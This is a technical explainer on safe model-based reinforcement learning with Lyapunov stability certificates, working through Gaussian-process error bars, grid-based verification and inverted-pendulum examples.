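# Model-based safe reinforcement learning with stability guarantees: when a learned dynamics model can be trusted for control

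## Learned dynamics, stability and regions of attraction

Model-based safe reinforcement learning with stability guarantees is a family of methods that let a machine improve its own control through experience without entering a state from which it cannot recover. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, observes what happens and how well it did, and adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Model-based methods also learn a dynamics model, a function that predicts the machine's next state from its current state and action. The stability guarantee comes from a method in control theory that Aleksandr Lyapunov developed in the late nineteenth century to prove that a system will settle down.

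An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes. In an Atari game, a bad move loses some points. On a real machine, as Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, it may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot get out of, and a robot helicopter may fly into the ground. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, attribute this to the usual algorithms, which produce a good policy only in the long run and try policies along the way that can break the hardware. Even for a simple motor-driven laboratory pendulum, the research centre DFKI warns users to stay out of the plane of the swing and keep an emergency stop at hand, and it recommends a safety net in case the pendulum flies off.

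A policy learned entirely inside a model may fail on the real system even if it never fails in the model, because the model is an approximation. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) warn in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems with Gaussian Processes* that a safe region computed from a model can contain states that are unsafe on the real system. The remedy is to track how wrong the model could be and to run only policies that are provably stable for every system consistent with the data.

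### The system and the learned model

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the action u, fixes what happens next. For a pendulum on a motor these are the angle and the angular velocity, and the action is the torque. With time cut into steps, the dynamics are a function f:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) = h(xₜ, uₜ) + g(xₜ, uₜ)

Here h is the prior model, which an engineer can write down from physics, and g is the error in h, which is not known in advance. In the pendulum experiment of Berkenkamp and colleagues, h is a linear approximation with too small a mass and no friction, so g includes the resulting errors. Once a policy π picks the actions, the next state depends only on the current one, and the resulting system xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)) is called the closed loop. Changing the policy changes the closed loop, even though f stays the same.

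The agent learns about g by driving the machine to some state, applying an action and measuring, with some noise, where it ends up. A prediction alone is not enough for safety, because it doesn't indicate how much data supports it. The learned model therefore returns both a prediction μ(x, u) and a standard deviation σ(x, u), which is typically small near the data and large far from them. Multiplying σ by a confidence multiplier β gives an error bar. The whole approach assumes that, with a stated high probability, the true next state lies within βσ of μ at all states and actions at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that provides both μ and σ, but their safety proof holds for any model that satisfies this assumption.

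### A pendulum that can fall

The standard test case is the inverted pendulum, a rod with a weight at its end that a motor at the pivot has to keep upright. *Adaptive Data Harvesting for Efficient Neural Network Learning with Universal Constraints* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark. Its equation of motion is

m l² θ″ = m g l sin θ − λ θ′ + u

where θ is the angle from upright, θ′ and θ″ are the angular velocity and acceleration, m is the mass, l the length, λ the friction coefficient and u the torque. (In this formula g is the acceleration due to gravity, not the model error.)

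The term mgl sin θ is the torque from gravity pulling the pendulum away from upright, and it grows with the tilt. Suppose the motor's maximum torque is half of mgl. Gravity matches it where sin θ = ½, at 30 degrees. A pendulum at rest at 35 degrees will fall under any policy, because even full torque toward upright is too weak to hold it.

Whether the pendulum can recover depends on its speed as well as its angle. Without friction, a pendulum with all its mass at the end of a one-metre rod will fall if it passes through upright faster than about 1.6 radians per second (about 90 degrees per second), because full torque against the motion cannot stop it before 30 degrees. A pendulum at 35 degrees can still return to upright if it is already moving back fast enough. The states from which a policy can recover therefore form a region in the plane of angle and velocity, and no single cut-off angle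 describes it.

A pendulum that has fallen can sometimes be brought upright again. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) studies a pendulum whose torque limit is only 0.225 of mgl, enough to balance gravity up to 13 degrees. The paper's controllers bring it upright from hanging straight down by adding energy over several swings. When later papers describe the pendulum as unrecoverable past some angle, this is true only of pushing it straight back up, unless something prevents the full swing, as the floor does for a robot that has to balance on legs.

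A policy makes the upright position asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the upright position. A set is forward invariant if the closed loop never leaves it once inside. Under Berkenkamp and colleagues' definition of safety, neither a change of policy nor an exploratory action may take the system out of the region of attraction.

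The region of attraction depends on the policy as well as the physical system. For example, a policy that never uses more than a tenth of the available torque could not hold the pendulum beyond about 3 degrees. The region also depends on f, which is partly unknown, so it is not known beforehand. *Adaptive Data Harvesting for Efficient Neural Network Learning with Universal Constraints* notes that states at the region's edge can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between recovery and failure, so a small classification error is enough to confuse the two.

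### Lyapunov's one-step test

Testing for convergence directly would mean following infinitely many starting states for an unlimited time. With a Lyapunov function, it is enough to check single steps. This is a function v of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step of the closed loop. The usual analogy is the kinetic energy of a ball rolling on a flat surface, which friction reduces until the ball stops. The level set V(c) contains all states where v is at most c.

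The theorem for known dynamics runs as follows. Let f, π and v be continuous, and let V(c) be closed and bounded. If

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

for every x in V(c) other than the target, and the target maps to itself, then every trajectory that starts in V(c) stays in V(c) and converges to the target. So V(c) lies inside the region of attraction.

The first half holds because a state in V(c) has v at most c and its successor has a smaller v, so the successor is also in V(c). For convergence, v keeps falling along a trajectory and cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit. Suppose that limit were a positive number a. The trajectory would then stay in the set of states with v between a and c. This set is closed and bounded, and the one-step fall of v is continuous and positive on it, so the fall is always at least some d > 0. After enough steps v would be below a, a contradiction. The limit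 is therefore zero, and since only the target has v = 0, the trajectory converges to the target.

The closed loop xₜ₊₁ = xₜ³, whose state is a single number, illustrates the test with v(x) = x². The next value of v is x⁶, which is less than x² exactly when x is nonzero and lies between −1 and 1. So every level set with c below 1 passes. Starting from 0.9, the state goes to 0.73, 0.39 and 0.06, while from 1.1 it goes to 1.33, 2.36 and 13.

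The test is sufficient for stability but not necessary. For example, the closed loop that maps (a, b) to (2b, 0) brings every state to the origin within two steps, yet the squared distance a² + b² is not a Lyapunov function for it, because it rises from 1 to 4 in the first step from (0, 1). The function a² + 5b² is a Lyapunov function for this loop. A failed test may therefore mean that the loop is unstable or only that v was unsuitable, and a level set that passes may be much smaller than the true region of attraction.

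We still have to check infinitely many states, though only for one step each. A finite check is possible with a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. For x³ between −1 and 1, the constant is 3, so inputs 0.01 apart give outputs at most 0.03 apart. If v falls by a wide enough margin at the points of a fine grid, it must also fall between them. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume such constants for the dynamics and for every policy they consider. They also have a more basic reason for this assumption, since the slightest change of policy in a discontinuous system can produce drastically different behaviour.

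### Other things that "safe" can mean

Stability is one of several notions of safety in this literature, and even on the pendulum a controller can satisfy one notion while violating another. Suppose the pendulum still has a one-metre rod and a torque limit of half mgl, but there is now a sheet of glass where the rod would hit it at a tilt of 15 degrees.

Many methods define safety as staying out of forbidden states. Some use a barrier function, which defines an allowed set and comes with a condition that keeps the closed-loop system inside it. Others use reachability analysis, which computes the states from which some policy can avoid the forbidden ones forever. A policy that holds the pendulum at a steady lean of 10 degrees is safe in this sense because it never touches the glass, but it does not stabilise the upright position. A policy that does stabilise the upright position can still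 be unsafe. If the pendulum starts upright at 1.5 radians per second, the rod would swing out to about 20 degrees before coming back, even with full torque against it, and would hit the glass on the way. An engineer who wants both properties can look for a certified level set that contains no forbidden state.

Safety can also be defined as a limit on expected cost. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem, with states, actions, random transitions and rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost whose expected total must stay below a budget. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this framework and want the constraint to hold during training as well as afterwards. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, choose it because it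 can express several other notions of safety. Because the constraint applies to an average, it can allow occasional failures. If hitting the glass costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that breaks it in one trial out of two hundred is within the budget. With a budget of zero, the policy must never hit the glass, apart from events of probability zero. Chow and colleagues use Lyapunov functions to enforce this cost constraint, so "Lyapunov" in a paper's title does not necessarily mean that the paper proves convergence of a physical state.

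Stability of the learned model is easily confused with stability of the real system, which is the sense used here. In 2019 Manek and Kolter built neural networks whose learned dynamics are stable by construction, with a Lyapunov function trained alongside, but this guarantees only that the network's dynamics are stable. Suppose a learned model has two thirds of the pendulum's true mass. In the model, the same motor can hold the rod at up to 49 degrees from upright, so a correct proof about the model may certify recovery from rest at 40 degrees, even though the real pendulum falls when released there. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) certifies a pendulum controller on a neural-network model of the dynamics, then simulates the controller on the original equations. The controller also works in these simulations, even from outside the certified region, which is encouraging. But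 the simulations cover only a set of trajectories, and the certificate does not extend to the original equations without a bound on the model's error.

### Where the approach came from

Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto proposed combining reinforcement learning with Lyapunov-based control in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2000), and Perkins and Barto developed the idea two years later. Rather than verify what the agent has learned, they design a few controllers by hand that all lower the same Lyapunov function, and let the agent choose only among these. Suppose the function starts at v and every available choice lowers it by at least a fixed Δ until the state enters the goal set. Then even an agent that chooses at random reaches the goal set within v/Δ steps, rounded up.

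Their pendulum has unit mass, length and gravity, so its energy is 1 + cos θ + ½θ′², which equals 2 when it stands still upright. Torque in the direction of motion adds energy, and v is the energy still missing. One simulated agent could choose only between two controllers that add energy. In its first ten test trials it always reached the goal, after 25.4 seconds on average. A second agent had the same two controllers plus two constant torques that need not add energy. It missed the goal in 4% of those early trials and averaged 70.7 seconds, so access to the energy-adding controllers was not enough to guarantee success. An agent with no energy-based controllers missed the goal in about half of the trials and averaged 584 seconds. That comparison is less clean because this agent had to steer the pendulum all the way to upright, while the others could stop controlling it once it had enough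 energy.

After 20,000 learning trials the order had reversed. Over the last thousand test trials the restricted agent took 21.0 seconds, the second 19.8 and the unrestricted one 18.7. The quickest way to swing the pendulum up is to push against its motion near the end of each swing, so that it turns round sooner. This briefly lowers the energy, which the constraint forbids.

All of this assumed known dynamics. Perkins and Barto note that when the dynamics are known, the agent does not strictly need to learn on the machine, because it can learn in simulation, where safety is not an issue. For unknown dynamics, they could only conjecture that if one function is a Lyapunov function for a whole class of possible systems, much the same design should work for any system in the class.

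AI safety researchers approached the problem through exploration. Amodei and colleagues list safe exploration among their five practical problems and consider it arguably the most studied of them. They observe that common exploration rules choose random or untried actions and do nothing to avoid dangerous ones. Engineers can hard-code an override, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it is too near the ground, but only if they can list in advance what might go wrong. For an agent running a power grid, that list could be very long. One alternative they sketch is to allow any exploratory action from which a model predicts a trusted policy could recover. For example, a helicopter may dive if the model predicts that it can still pull out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, calls for agents that respect safety constraints during initial learning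 as well as in normal operation.

The two papers by Berkenkamp's group combined these lines of work. In the 2016 paper, the policy is fixed, and experiments on the system gradually enlarge the region in which it is known to be safe. In the 2017 paper, the policy also changes, starting from one that stabilises some small region. Requiring the decrease condition to hold for all dynamics inside the model's error bars extends the theorem for known f to an f that is only partly known. The demonstration again used a simulated pendulum.

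*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) has since proposed a general approach to seeking guarantees for AI systems, which uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the specification relative to the model. A stability certificate is a small case of this approach. The world model is the dynamics model and its error bars, the specification is convergence from a level set, and the verifier is the check of the decrease condition.

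## Certifying stability with an uncertain model

For known dynamics, a level set V(c) belongs to the region of attraction if v decreases in one step from every state in the set except the target. A learned model predicts the next state only to within an error bar, and a computer can query the model at only finitely many states. Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore requires the predicted decrease in v at each grid point to be large enough to cover both the model's error and how much the change in v could vary between neighbouring grid points.

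### From an error in the state to an error in v

Fix a policy π and a state x. The model predicts the next state μ(x, π(x)), and the true next state lies within βσ(x, π(x)) of it. For the decrease condition, only the value of v at the next state matters. If L_v is a Lipschitz constant of v, then

|v(f(x, π(x))) − v(μ(x, π(x)))| ≤ L_v βσ(x, π(x))

and v at the true next state is at most

U(x) = v(μ(x, π(x))) + L_v βσ(x, π(x)).

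If U(x) < v(x), then v falls at x for every system inside the error bars, including the real one. Distance here means the sum of the absolute differences between the components of two states. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) restates the result for Euclidean distance. Either distance works, as long as all the constants use the same one.

The bound L_v βσ includes a Lipschitz constant because v is usually nonlinear. A Gaussian process gives a normal distribution for the next state, but the resulting distribution of v generally has no convenient form. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, avoid this problem by working in continuous time, where the rate of change of v is the gradient of v times the velocity. This is linear in the unknown part of the dynamics, so an error bar on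 the dynamics directly gives one on the rate of change, but they have to measure velocities as well as states. The bound L_v βσ needs neither a distribution nor velocity measurements, but it is pessimistic because it assumes every model error points in the direction in which v increases fastest.

With probability at least 1 − δ, U is an upper bound at all states and actions and after every update of the model. The bounds have to hold jointly, because a single state where v rises can invalidate the certificate for the whole level set. Once they hold, the rest of the proof is deterministic, so the risk does not grow with the number of steps the policy runs. (The next section covers how to choose β so that they hold.) Berkenkamp and colleagues also use the joint guarantee to combine updates. After each update, they intersect the new interval for v at the next state with all earlier ones, so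 the upper bound for a given state and action never rises as data arrive.

### From grid points to every state

A level set contains infinitely many states, so we still can't check U(x) < v(x) at each one. Instead, we use a grid over the state space in which every state x is within distance τ of a grid point x̂. With a single state variable, the grid points can be 2τ apart.

Moving from x̂ to x changes the state by at most τ. It also changes the action, by at most L_π τ if L_π is a Lipschitz constant of the policy. State and action together therefore move by at most (L_π + 1)τ. With a Lipschitz constant L_f for the dynamics, the next state moves by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and v at the next state by at most L_v L_f (L_π + 1)τ. Meanwhile, v at the current state changes by at most L_v τ. In the worst case these changes add up, which gives

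v(f(x, π(x))) − v(x) ≤ v(f(x̂, π(x̂))) − v(x̂) + L_Δv τ

with L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

Since v(f(x̂, π(x̂))) is at most U(x̂), the right-hand side is negative whenever

U(x̂) < v(x̂) − L_Δv τ.

If the inequality holds at every grid point of V(c), then with probability at least 1 − δ the decrease condition holds throughout V(c) and, by the theorem for known dynamics, V(c) lies in the region of attraction.

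The published statement needs a small correction at the edge of the level set. It requires the check only at grid points inside V(c), but the grid point nearest to a state just inside the edge can lie just outside. Checking all grid points where v is at most c + L_v τ is enough, because v cannot rise by more than L_v τ over a distance τ.

The premises enter the proof as follows:

1. The error bars contain the true dynamics at all states, actions and updates at once, with probability 1 − δ. This makes U an upper bound. It is the only premise that involves probability.
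2. v has a known Lipschitz constant L_v. The proof uses it to convert the model's error into an error in v, and again to compare v at neighbouring states.
3. The true dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant L_f. This enters only in the step from grid points to other states. Since f is partly unknown, L_f has to come from an assumption about the unknown part g. If the assumed value is too low, every grid point can pass while v rises somewhere in between.
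4. The policy has a known Lipschitz constant L_π, which enters at the same step. This premise is easier to satisfy, because the designer chooses the policy. For their neural network policy, Berkenkamp and colleagues compute a conservative estimate.
5. The target maps to itself, and v meets the other conditions of the theorem for known dynamics. These turn a one-step decrease into convergence.
6. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the controller observes the state exactly. Without this, v(f(x, π(x))) would not be the value of v at the next state.
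7. Some separate argument proves stability very close to the target, where the grid check always fails.

### How accurate the model has to be

Rearranging the certificate gives

L_v βσ(x, π(x)) < v(x) − v(μ(x, π(x))) − L_Δv τ.

The left side is the model's error bar, converted into units of v. The right side is the predicted fall in v, minus the margin for the grid. So for stability, a model can be trusted at x when its error bar is smaller than the predicted fall in v.

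A crude model is good enough by this standard where the policy drives v down steeply, but even a precise one may be inadequate where v barely changes. Whether a model can be trusted therefore depends on the policy as much as on the model, and changing the policy can make a trustworthy model useless even if the data stay the same.

### An example with one state variable

In a simple example, the state is a single number x and the target is zero. The prior model predicts a next state of 1.2x + u, so without control (u = 0) the predicted state moves 20% further from zero at every step. Under the policy u = −0.7x, the predicted next state is 0.5x. With the Lyapunov function v(x) = |x|, L_v = 1 and the predicted fall in v is 0.5|x|.

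Suppose that L_f = 1.5. The prior model accounts for 1.2 of this, which leaves 0.3 for the unknown error g. Suppose also that under this policy the error bar is βσ(x) = 0.1 + 0.2x², which grows away from the target because the data lie mostly near it. Then L_Δv = 1.5 × 1.7 + 1 = 3.55, and a grid point passes if

0.5|x| + 0.1 + 0.2x² < \|x\| − 3.55τ.

This is a quadratic inequality in |x|. The table gives its solutions for several grids and for a second error bar that more data might give.

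| Error bar βσ(x) | τ | Margin 3.55τ | Range of \|x\| with certified decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.2x² | 0.1 | 0.355 | none |
| 0.1 + 0.2x² | 0.05 | 0.178 | 0.83 to 1.67 |
| 0.1 + 0.2x² | 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.31 to 2.19 |
| 0.1 + 0.2x² | towards 0 | towards 0 | 0.22 to 2.28 |
| 0.02 + 0.05x² | 0.1 | 0.355 | 0.82 to 9.2 |
| 0.02 + 0.05x² | 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.11 to 9.9 |

At x = 1 the prediction is poor, with an error bar of 0.3, or 60% of the predicted next state. The test still passes easily with τ = 0.01 because the predicted fall is 0.5. At x = 0.2 the error bar is about 0.11, and the test fails because the predicted fall is 0.1. Under the weaker policy u = −0.3x, the predicted fall is a tenth of |x|, which is below the original error bar everywhere, so the test would fail however fine the grid.

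With the original error bar, nothing can be certified when τ is above about 0.06, and reducing τ from 0.05 to 0.01 more than doubles the certified range. Refining the grid further gains little, because the model's error then limits the range. Better data move the outer edge from about 2.2 to 9.9. Finer grids take more computing time, and the number of points rises steeply with the number of state variables, while more data require experiments on the machine. In the simulated pendulum of the 2016 paper, the certified region was still smaller than the true one after 100 measurements. Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute this to the grid margin and note that a smaller τ would enlarge the region.

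The margin is also larger than necessary. The formula for L_Δv adds the effects of a change in x and the resulting change in u, although in this example the policy pushes against the drift and the two effects partly cancel. The predicted closed loop has a slope of 0.5. The unknown error can add at most 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51, so the true closed loop has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.01, while the formula uses 2.55. With the tighter bound, the margin would be 2.01τ, and even the grid with τ = 0.1 would certify the range from 1.01 to 1.49.

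The choice of v can matter even more. Suppose we replace |x| with x² for states between −2.5 and 2.5. Both functions have the same level sets, and whenever one falls, so does the other. But the Lipschitz constant of x² on this interval is 5, so the error bar on v becomes 0.5 + x². The predicted fall is only x² − 0.25x² = 0.75x², which is always smaller than the error bar, so the test fails everywhere, even without a grid margin. It fails because L_v applies the steepest slope of x² even to states where the function is nearly flat. Berkenkamp and colleagues use local Lipschitz constants for v in their experiments and report that this greatly speeds up exploration without affecting the guarantees.

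The 2017 paper defines Lyapunov functions as continuously differentiable, and |x| has a kink at zero, but this does no harm here. The paper uses differentiability to obtain the Lipschitz constant L_v, and it assumes that the gradient vanishes only at the target to ensure that level sets are connected. Both properties clearly hold for |x|, since its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its level sets are intervals. The decrease condition compares v at two states and does not use its derivative. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, prove the stability theorem for any continuous v, and Berkenkamp's thesis requires only a Lipschitz v with connected level sets. The kink would matter in continuous time, where the decrease condition uses the gradient of v.

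### The gap around the target

With τ = 0.01 and the original error bar, the test fails for |x| below 0.31, although the model predicts that the state halves from there too. The test fails near the target for any Lyapunov function, because v cannot fall by more than its current value, which tends to zero as x approaches the target. The margin L_Δv τ does not shrink, and neither does the error bar unless the model becomes exact at the target.

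Model error or grid spacing alone is enough to make the test fail near the target. The test would fail up to |x| = 0.07 with a perfect model and τ = 0.01, and up to |x| = 0.22 with an infinitely fine grid and the original error bar. Berkenkamp and colleagues exclude the target from their level sets, but this removes only that point, and the test still fails at the points around it.

In this example the gap is forward invariant, meaning that a state inside it stays inside. If |x| is at most 0.31, the next state is at most 0.155 + 0.1 + 0.019, or about 0.27, away from zero. When |x| is between 0.31 and 2.19, v falls by at least a fixed amount at every step, so a state that starts there enters the gap after finitely many steps and then stays. This proves that the state ends up within 0.31 of the target, but not that it reaches the target. The weaker result is enough for some machines, such as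 a pendulum that only needs to stay within a degree of upright.

Convergence can fail inside the gap. Suppose the unknown error g is 0.3(x − u), capped at 0.1 in either direction. It is zero at the target, has a Lipschitz constant of 0.3 and never exceeds the error bar, so it satisfies all our assumptions about the dynamics. Under the policy u = −0.7x, the error adds 0.51x near the target, and the next state is 1.01x. A state that starts at 0.1 moves 1% farther from the target each step and settles at 0.2.

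A constant error of 0.1 would also make the state settle at 0.2, but it would violate the assumption that the target maps to itself. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016) make the same assumption and remark that convergence cannot be proved without it, although one could still show that the state stays bounded.

To close the gap, the 2017 paper assumes an initial policy π₀ that already stabilises the system in a small region around the target. (A later section discusses where such a policy comes from.) Berkenkamp and colleagues treat every state in this region, paired with the action π₀ takes there, as having passed the test from the outset. They do this by setting the first upper bound on v at the next state to v(x) − L_Δv τ for these pairs.

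Taken literally, that bound is false close to the target. At x = 0.02 in the example, it would put v at the next state below −0.0155, but v is never negative. The actual reason for including these pairs, given in the appendix, is to allow initial policies that are safe but do not meet the strict decrease requirement.

The proof works if we keep the two arguments separate. Outside the initial region, the grid check shows that v falls. Inside it, we rely on the assumption about π₀, provided that π₀ keeps the state in the region and brings it to the target. The region has to extend slightly past the inner edge of the certified range, so that there is no gap between the states covered by the two arguments. In the example, |x| ≤ 0.35 would be enough. The 2016 paper uses a simpler version of this structure. It assumes that v falls throughout a known level set around the target, and takes the union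 of this set and whatever the grid check certifies.

The assumption covers only the actions of π₀. If a learned policy acts differently near the target, its state-action pairs there must pass the ordinary test, and they cannot. For example, the prior model predicts that u = −1.2x brings the state to zero in one step, but if the error bar is unchanged, this policy still fails the test for |x| up to about 0.15. A new policy must therefore either agree with π₀ in the initial region, without exceeding L_π where it departs from π₀, or have its own proof of stability in that region. The practical algorithm in the 2017 paper optimises a neural network over the whole grid, and its published listing has no step that ensures either condition.

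A separate proof can use the slope of the closed loop at the target. Bof and colleagues give the standard result, by which a system with one state variable is asymptotically stable at the target if this slope lies strictly between −1 and 1. The result guarantees stability only in some neighbourhood of unstated size, so we must still show that the neighbourhood covers the gap. It also requires a bound on the slope of the model's error, which a bound on the error's size does not provide. In the example, the slope of the true closed loop is at most 0.5 + 1.7L_g, where L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g. This is below 1 if L_g is below about 0.294. We assumed 0.3, which is slightly too large to rule out the system that moves slowly away from the target.

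### One-step and many-step errors

A common objection to learned dynamics models is that their errors compound. Predicting 50 steps ahead normally means feeding each predicted state back into the model as the next input, so each later step starts from a slightly wrong state and adds a new error.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the result. Let Δ be the largest one-step error and K the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the model and the true system. For a fixed sequence of actions, the error eₙ after n steps is at most K times the previous error plus a new error Δ, so

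eₙ ≤ Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

With Δ = 0.01 and K = 1.1, the bound is 0.16 after 10 steps and about 11.6 after 50, more than a thousand times the one-step error. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models. If K is below 1, the error never exceeds Δ/(1 − K).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an approximate version of the same exponential growth and adds that planning can make it worse, because an agent planning with a flawed model may find plans that look good only because of the flaws. The same growth occurs in methods that bound all the states a system might reach. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) greatly reduces the uncertainty it carries from step to step, but its reachable sets still grow exponentially with the horizon when the Lipschitz constant exceeds 1.

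The stability certificate uses only one-step predictions. The grid check covers every state in the level set V(c). If the real state is in V(c), the check shows that the next real state is also in V(c) and has a smaller v. The controller then measures the new state, and the same check applies from there. The certificate never feeds a prediction back into the model, so a one-step error of 0.01 enters the proof as 0.01 L_v, however long the system runs.

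Part of the difference is due to feedback, which also helps with many-step predictions. Suppose the model in the example has a constant one-step error of 0.1. If the controller fixes ten actions in advance, the growth factor is 1.2 and the bound on the prediction error reaches 2.6. If it follows u = −0.7x, the factor in the model is 0.5 and the bound stays below 0.2. Berkenkamp notes in his thesis that the predicted sets for a fixed sequence of actions can quickly grow large, because the sequence does not allow for later corrections.

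In return, the certificate gives much less detail than a trajectory prediction. It guarantees that the state stays within a level set but does not give its position at any particular time. For example, the model predicts that from x = 2 the state will be within 0.31 of the target after three steps. If the error at every step is the largest that the original error bar allows, we can only be sure that the state gets that close within twelve steps.

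## When a model's stated uncertainty can be believed

The stability proof requires the model's error to stay within βσ at all states, actions and model updates simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. A learning algorithm returns a standard deviation σ for any state and action, but σ may be too small, so the multiplier β must be large enough to compensate.

### One point and all points

A high chance that each error bar contains the truth is a much weaker condition than a high chance that they all do, but the two are easily confused. If the model's error is normally distributed, an error bar of two standard deviations contains the truth about 95% of the time at any one state and action. On a grid of 1,000 states, we should then expect about 45 bars to miss. If the errors were independent, the chance that none missed would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. Errors at neighbouring states are usually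 similar, which raises that chance, but we can't calculate by how much from the 95% figure alone.

Covering many points doesn't necessarily require a much larger β. If each of 1,000 error bars misses with probability at most 1 in 100,000, they all hold with probability at least 99%, regardless of how the errors are correlated. For normal errors, this requires a β of about 4.4, and covering a million points with the same 99% probability requires about 5.7. However, this covers only the listed points at one moment, and it assumes that σ is the standard deviation of the error.

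The meaning of a probabilistic guarantee also depends on what is treated as random. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes a setting in which the unknown function is fixed and only the data are random. A 99% guarantee then means that if someone repeated the whole learning process on the same machine with fresh measurement noise, the error bars would hold throughout in at least 99% of the repetitions. This must be true for every machine that satisfies the assumptions, so a method that works well on most machines but badly on a few does not provide this guarantee.

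### How a Gaussian process computes its error bars

The vector z combines a state and an action. A Gaussian process starts from a kernel k(z, z′), which describes how similar the model error g is expected to be at z and z′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²), which equals 1 when the two points coincide and is close to zero when they are several length scales ℓ apart.

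Each measurement gives a value yᵢ, the observed next state minus the prior model's prediction h(zᵢ). After n measurements, the estimate of g and its variance are

mₙ(z) = kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ yₙ

σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ kₙ(z)

Here yₙ lists the measured values, kₙ(z) lists the kernel values between z and each measured point, the matrix Kₙ contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured points, and λ is the noise variance that the regression assumes. The prediction μ is h + mₙ. (If the state has several components, Berkenkamp and colleagues add up their standard deviations.)

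Suppose we take one measurement with λ = 0.01. σ is 1 everywhere before the measurement, and afterwards it is 0.10 at the measured point, 0.80 one length scale away and almost exactly 1 at three length scales. The measurement reduces uncertainty almost only in its neighbourhood, as it should.

The formula for the variance, however, does not contain the measured values. If the model predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a measurement of 5 leads to the same σ as a measurement of 0. So σ depends on where the data are and on the kernel, which determines how far each measurement's influence extends. If the real function varies faster than the kernel implies, σ will be too small between the data points, and surprising measurements will not correct it while the kernel stays fixed.

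In practice, engineers do adjust the kernel. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) review the usual method in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*. It chooses the length scale and similar parameters that make the observed data most probable, but they warn that the search can end in a poor local optimum. The standard bounds on β assume a kernel chosen before the data arrive. According to Fiedler and colleagues, theory that allows for adjusting the kernel as data arrive is only slowly emerging.

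### How large β has to be

To bound the error of the estimate, we need some limit on how complicated g can be. Each kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains all weighted sums of kernel bumps, g(z) = Σ αᵢ k(zᵢ, z), and their limits. The RKHS norm of such a sum is given by

‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

For a kernel with k(z, z) = 1, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3, and no value of g can exceed its norm. If the kernel is differentiable, a limit on the norm also limits the slope of g, which gives the Lipschitz constant used in the grid check.

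Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the norm of g is at most a known number B_g and use

βₙ = B_g + 4R √(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

R, which the paper also writes as σ, is the scale of the measurement noise. Noise that always stays between −R and R qualifies.

The term B_g covers the error that would remain with perfect measurements, because the data don't determine g between the measured points. The rest of β covers noise. A smaller δ makes β larger, but only through a logarithm. The information capacity γₙ is the most information that n measurements could provide about g, defined as the largest value of ½ ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) over all choices of n points. It reflects the number of separate places where noise could distort the estimate. For the common kernels, γₙ grows more slowly than n.

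With B_g = 1, R = 0.1, γₙ = 20 and δ = 0.01, β is about 3.0. Reducing the failure probability δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises β only to 3.2, whereas raising B_g to 10 raises it to about 12. Uncertainty about the norm, which calls for a larger B_g, can therefore increase β much more than requiring higher confidence does.

Increasing β by a factor of four can make certification impossible. In the one-variable example, we could certify states up to 2.28 from the target on a very fine grid with an error bar of 0.1 + 0.2x². If that bar came from β = 3, raising β to 12 would make it 0.4 + 0.8x², which is larger than the predicted fall of 0.5|x| at every x, so we could not certify any state. More data would help, because quadrupling the smaller bar, 0.02 + 0.05x², still leaves a certified range from about 0.17 to 2.33.

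The formula also needs a condition that Berkenkamp and colleagues leave out. The theorem behind it, by Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), has a factor of √2 where Berkenkamp and colleagues use a more cautious 4. As Fiedler and colleagues state it, the theorem requires λ to be at least 1, however small the real noise is. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead set λ to the noise variance, which makes σ much smaller.

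With 100 measurements at the same state and action, and normal noise of standard deviation 0.01, the estimate is practically the average of the measurements, and both its standard error and σ are 0.001. For B_g = 0.5, γₙ = 20 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives β = 0.70. The error bar therefore extends 0.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate and contains the true value only about half the time.

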